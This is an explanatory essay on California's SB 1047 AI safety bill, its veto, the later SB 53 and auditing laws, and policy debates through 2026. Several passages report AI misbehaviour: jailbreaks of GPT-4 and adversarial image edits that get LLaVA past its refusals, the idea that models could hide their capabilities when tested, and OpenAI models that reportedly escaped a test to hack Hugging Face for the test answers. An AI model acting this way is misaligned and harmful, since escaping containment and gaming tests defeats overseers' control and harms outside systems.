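Two House Democrats from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), still objected after the August amendments. They wrote that the bill would push developers of highly capable systems towards closed models, although openness makes AI more transparent and lets small firms compete. They also doubted that the bill would stop anyone from building a weapon, because a developer in another state could publish a model and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools that weapon-makers need.

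The first objection is largely correct as a prediction about very dangerous models, but the bill was partly meant to prevent their unrestricted release. The second applies to almost any state law on software. It is weaker than it looks, because Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, has its headquarters in California, and the bill would also have covered out-of-state companies offering models there. The objection is strong in the case of foreign developers, because California could hardly have enforced the law against them.

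### Lessig's case for the bill

The bill required developers to have a shutdown capability and to describe when they would use it. Several members of Congress had written to Wiener that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" around open models. Lessig, who founded Creative Commons, an organisation that writes free licences for sharing creative work, answered their letter in The Nation on 30 August. His article, *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024), compared the shutdown capability to circuit breakers in an electrical grid, and nobody thinks that circuit breakers ruin the companies that make electrical products.

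He then argued that the bill would help open-source AI. A company that builds a product on an unreasonably dangerous model can itself be sued when the product hurts someone. If the developer can stop a runaway model, the company takes less risk by using it, and the model becomes more valuable.

This argument works for models that run on the developer's servers, but not very well for open-weight ones. Lessig stressed that the duty covered only models the developer controlled, so a startup running a downloaded copy would have got no circuit breaker from the developer. It might have gained from the published safety protocol and the test records behind it, but that benefit is smaller and isn't the one he described. He also wrote that the bill did nothing to restrict access to models, but it would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

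His point about existing law is more persuasive. Developers of ordinary software use licences to avoid paying for economic losses, but Lessig noted that a licence does not remove the general duty to take reasonable care. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that the bill created new liability, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when a contract governs the software. That is true between a developer and its customers, but the victims of a biological attack would have no contract with the developer, and their losses would not be purely financial. The bill might have added more liability for a cyberattack that only cost people money. It would also have let the attorney general ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred, which an ordinary victim can seldom do.

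### What Russell wanted instead

SB 1047 would not have required developers to prove their models safe, although some opponents said it would. Russell himself wanted something close to that requirement. In his Paris conversation with Bello, he said that AI needed something like the rules for medicines. A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it, and the regulator does not accept that this is too difficult or expensive. He thought AI companies that made the same objection should likewise be told to come back when they know how to show their products are safe.

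He conceded that nobody could yet write a general rule for what it means for a general-purpose system to be safe. In the meantime, he proposed "red lines", specific things a system must never do. His examples were copying itself, breaking into other computer systems and advising terrorists on biological weapons. A company would have to give some guarantee that its system would not cross them.

Russell had little faith in either of the two methods on which SB 1047 mostly relied, one of which was liability. He was speaking days after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had disabled computers around the world, and he said that the company's contract limited its liability to a refund. Even without that limit, he argued, CrowdStrike could not have paid for the damage, so "liability simply doesn't work as a deterrent". SB 1047 voided contract terms that waived or shifted liability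 for violations, but it did nothing about companies being unable to pay, and it did not require insurance. A company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it has no more to lose from one that is ten times worse.

The other method was testing, which he called ineffective for ensuring safety. Developers had tested GPT-4 at length, and users still found short strings of characters that made it do what its training was meant to prevent. His own group had made invisible changes to a picture of the Eiffel Tower and shown it to LLaVA, a model that accepts images and text. After 20 or 30 changes, the model would answer questions that it was supposed to refuse. Russell added that a system able to plan ahead might recognise a test and hide what it could do. He wanted mathematical guarantees instead, like an engineer's calculations for a tall building, and said these would require understanding how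 the systems work, which nobody did.

| | Russell in Paris | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Proof that the system will not cross red lines | The developer's own tests and reasonable care |
| If safety cannot be shown | No release | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| Copying itself | Forbidden | Not forbidden as such |
| Help with biological weapons | Forbidden | Matters if it creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties |
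| After harm | Liability does not deter | Penalties and damages |

SB 1047 was mild compared with Russell's standard, which would have made it very difficult in 2024 to release the weights of any powerful model or to sell access to one.

He does not seem to have explained publicly how he reconciled the two positions. The joint letter suggests an answer by calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and a first step. Someone who wanted proof of safety could consistently prefer a weak duty to none, especially when Congress was unlikely to pass anything stronger. Parts of the bill also didn't depend on testing or lawsuits being effective. Whistleblower protection, incident reports and published protocols would have given regulators information about what was happening inside the companies, which they would need before they could enforce red lines.

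This compromise carried some risk from Russell's point of view, because the reasonable care standard partly compared a developer with its competitors. If every company relied on tests that Russell considered inadequate, any of them could have argued that it had met the standard.

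## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and what has happened since?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it regulated models based on their size and cost. He hardly argued that it would kill innovation. Exactly a year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53. In July 2026 two AI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, and his administration has since recommended rules that are in some ways stricter than the ones he vetoed.

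### The veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI's capabilities and risks were developing.

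Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. If small models are dangerous, a law should cover more of them, but if large models mostly do harmless things, it should require less of them. A law can have both faults if it targets the wrong models, but Newsom did not propose a better threshold.

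Newsom wrote little about innovation in his veto message. He said the focus on large models came "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public, and he ended by warning against "unnecessarily thwarting" the technology's promise. So he accepted that the bill might slow innovation, but not that it would stop it. He did not mention startups, open-weight models, the shutdown duty or companies leaving the state, and gave no estimate of costs. He also rejected two of the opponents' arguments, writing that there was a real problem to solve and that California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

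Newsom may have had reasons other than those he published. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the technology industry's influence. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. He also said that AI companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Meta and Andrew Ng, who had both opposed the bill, welcomed the veto. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the "safeguards and policies" Newsom described mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it.

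The objection about high-risk environments makes sense for hiring software or medical devices, whose danger depends on where people use them. It is much less convincing for critical harms, because a chatbot that drafts emails might also answer a request for help with a biological weapon.

### The threshold in 2026

Newsom's objection to regulating models by size has held up better, though not quite for the reason he gave. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. SB 1047 would not have covered any of the models below 10^26 operations. Newsom had small, specialised systems in mind, whereas these are general-purpose models that needed less computing power because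 training methods had improved.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded the figure. If so, the company would have had a developer's duties for those models and would probably have applied many of the same procedures to the rest. But SB 1047 would not have required it to test a model trained with, say, 6 × 10^25 operations, however capable that model was.

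The Government Operations Agency could not have revised the operations threshold until 2027, too late for the models of 2026. Even then, revising it might not have helped much, because only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum cost. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, for example, a run of 6 × 10^25 operations costs $60 million, so the law would not cover the model even if the agency cut the threshold to 10^25.

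So Newsom was right that a fixed threshold would miss dangerous models. But that doesn't explain the veto well, because he later signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations and also ignores where people use it. SB 53 drops the $100 million condition, but it lets no agency change the threshold, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Newsom could reply that a crude threshold matters less when the duties attached to it are light. That is reasonable, but it would suggest that the weight of the duties mattered more to him than he said in 2024.

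### From the working group to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state write new rules, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The leaders of the resulting working group were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out on 17 June 2025.

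The group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders can check those disclosures. It did not endorse any bill. It viewed SB 1047's approach to thresholds more favourably than Newsom had, regarding computing power as the most attractive cost-based measure, though best combined with others. It also wrote that evidence had grown since its March draft that AI could help novices make weapons of mass destruction, or could escape human control.

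Wiener had already introduced SB 53, a narrower bill on whistleblowers and the CalCompute cluster. In July he expanded it to include the group's ideas on transparency, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill's authors later dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers, both to meet opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

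| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
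| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Release despite unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Liability for harm | Courts could award damages | No new liability |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's rules on information but almost none of its rules on conduct. It goes further than SB 1047 in one respect, requiring developers to report a model that deceives them about its own safety controls if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But a company with a weak safety plan still complies with the law if it publishes the plan and follows it.

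Russell supported SB 53 anyway. In a September 2025 statement reproduced by Senator Scott Wiener's office, he repeated his sandwich shop comparison, said that AI could cause catastrophes "in the near future", praised the legislature's thoughtfulness and urged Newsom to sign. The comparison fits SB 53 rather badly, since a health inspector can close a dirty sandwich shop, while SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop the release of a dangerous model. But Russell was comparing the bill with having no law at all, as he and his co-signatories had done in 2024.

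New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It also makes large developers publish their safety measures, and it requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, the deadline SB 1047 would have set. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by AEI, a Washington think tank.

### Independent auditors

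On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on the outside checks that SB 53 lacks. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared separate Californian standards. Moses (2026) pointed out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires developers to be audited. Under SB 813, a company that volunteers for verification can cite it in court if it is later sued over harm, but the verification doesn't settle the case.

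Russell had backed an earlier version of SB 813. He, Bengio, Hinton and Lessig were among those who signed a letter to legislators dated 17 April 2025, published by Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill. Under that version, the attorney general would have accredited private bodies to write safety standards, and developers who chose to meet them would have gained certain legal protections. The signatories called it "the most responsive, well-designed model yet". Taken literally, that ranks it above SB 1047, which the four professors had defended eight months earlier.

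The letter also attracted opponents of SB 1047, according to the political newsletter Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, whose summary does not name them. They had good reason to prefer SB 813, which was voluntary and reduced liability instead of adding to it. Russell's reasons are less obvious. He had said in Paris that liability does not deter AI companies, so he may have thought that giving some of it up was a small concession in return for outside experts setting the standards. But a voluntary scheme does nothing about companies that stay out of it, and careless companies are the most likely to stay out.

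### The Hugging Face attack and Newsom's change of position

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when the first serious case arose. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, got out of a test environment and carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the intrusion lasted for days and reached accounts on several other services before Hugging Face detected it.

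According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. That law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures somebody. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. He has a fairly good case on reporting, because SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt, assuming the models were large enough to be covered. It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, because a shutdown switch, for example, is of little use until somebody notices that something is wrong.

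The attack also counts against Newsom's view that regulation should depend on where people deploy a system. OpenAI was testing these models and had not deployed them in a hospital or a power station.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend tougher rules. Some of the ideas, including a kill switch, came from SB 1047, which he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

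The agencies' recommendations, which Newsom's office summarised on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go well beyond SB 1047:

- The state, not the companies, would set minimum safety standards for all AI developers. SB 1047 let each developer write its own protocol.
- Independent testing would be mandatory during training, development and deployment.
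- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Under SB 1047 the developer decided when to use the switch, unless the attorney general persuaded a court to intervene.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047 had no such provision.

They are only recommendations. On 7 December, state legislators introduced bills with similar aims, including emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

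### What became of the predictions

The four professors wrote in August 2024 that rejecting the bill's basic measures would be a mistake, and that this would become more evident within a year. By August 2025, there was moderate evidence that they were right. The working group had reported growing risks, based partly on the companies' own tests, but no incident had clearly shown that the veto was a mistake.

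The evidence from 2026 is far stronger. Kuang reported that the Hugging Face attack was one of several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and carried out cyberattacks on other companies. By November the California governor's office was describing dozens of recent escapes in which models exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, though it was then proposing new powers for the state. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Cuéllar co-wrote, says that risks that were hypothetical before SB 53 are now "serious, documented concerns".

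So the professors correctly predicted the direction of events but expected them somewhat too early. The incidents support their claim that the dangers were real, not entirely theoretical, as opponents had said. But the incidents don't show that SB 1047 would have reduced those dangers, and the Hugging Face attack did not meet the bill's definition of a critical harm.

The opponents' predictions are harder to check because the bill never took effect. The available figures show no sign that the AI industry is declining. In his veto message, Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, and two years later the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the same number for private companies. This is weak evidence, because the figure comes from the governor and his office may have reused an old list. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, went public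 in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Investment on that scale would probably have hidden any modest effect of state law. The figures also don't measure the cost of compliance or count founders who chose to start companies in Texas.

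SB 53 would be a poor test of SB 1047 even with better data. Opponents of SB 1047 mostly feared the shutdown duty, the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and liability for what other people do with a model. SB 53 contains none of these. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, many of which had already promised to do much of what it requires. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes. If companies have stayed in California under SB 53, that is evidence against the view that any state law on frontier AI would drive them out. But it is very weak evidence on whether Meta would have kept publishing its weights under SB 1047, or whether a small firm would have lost access to the model it built on.
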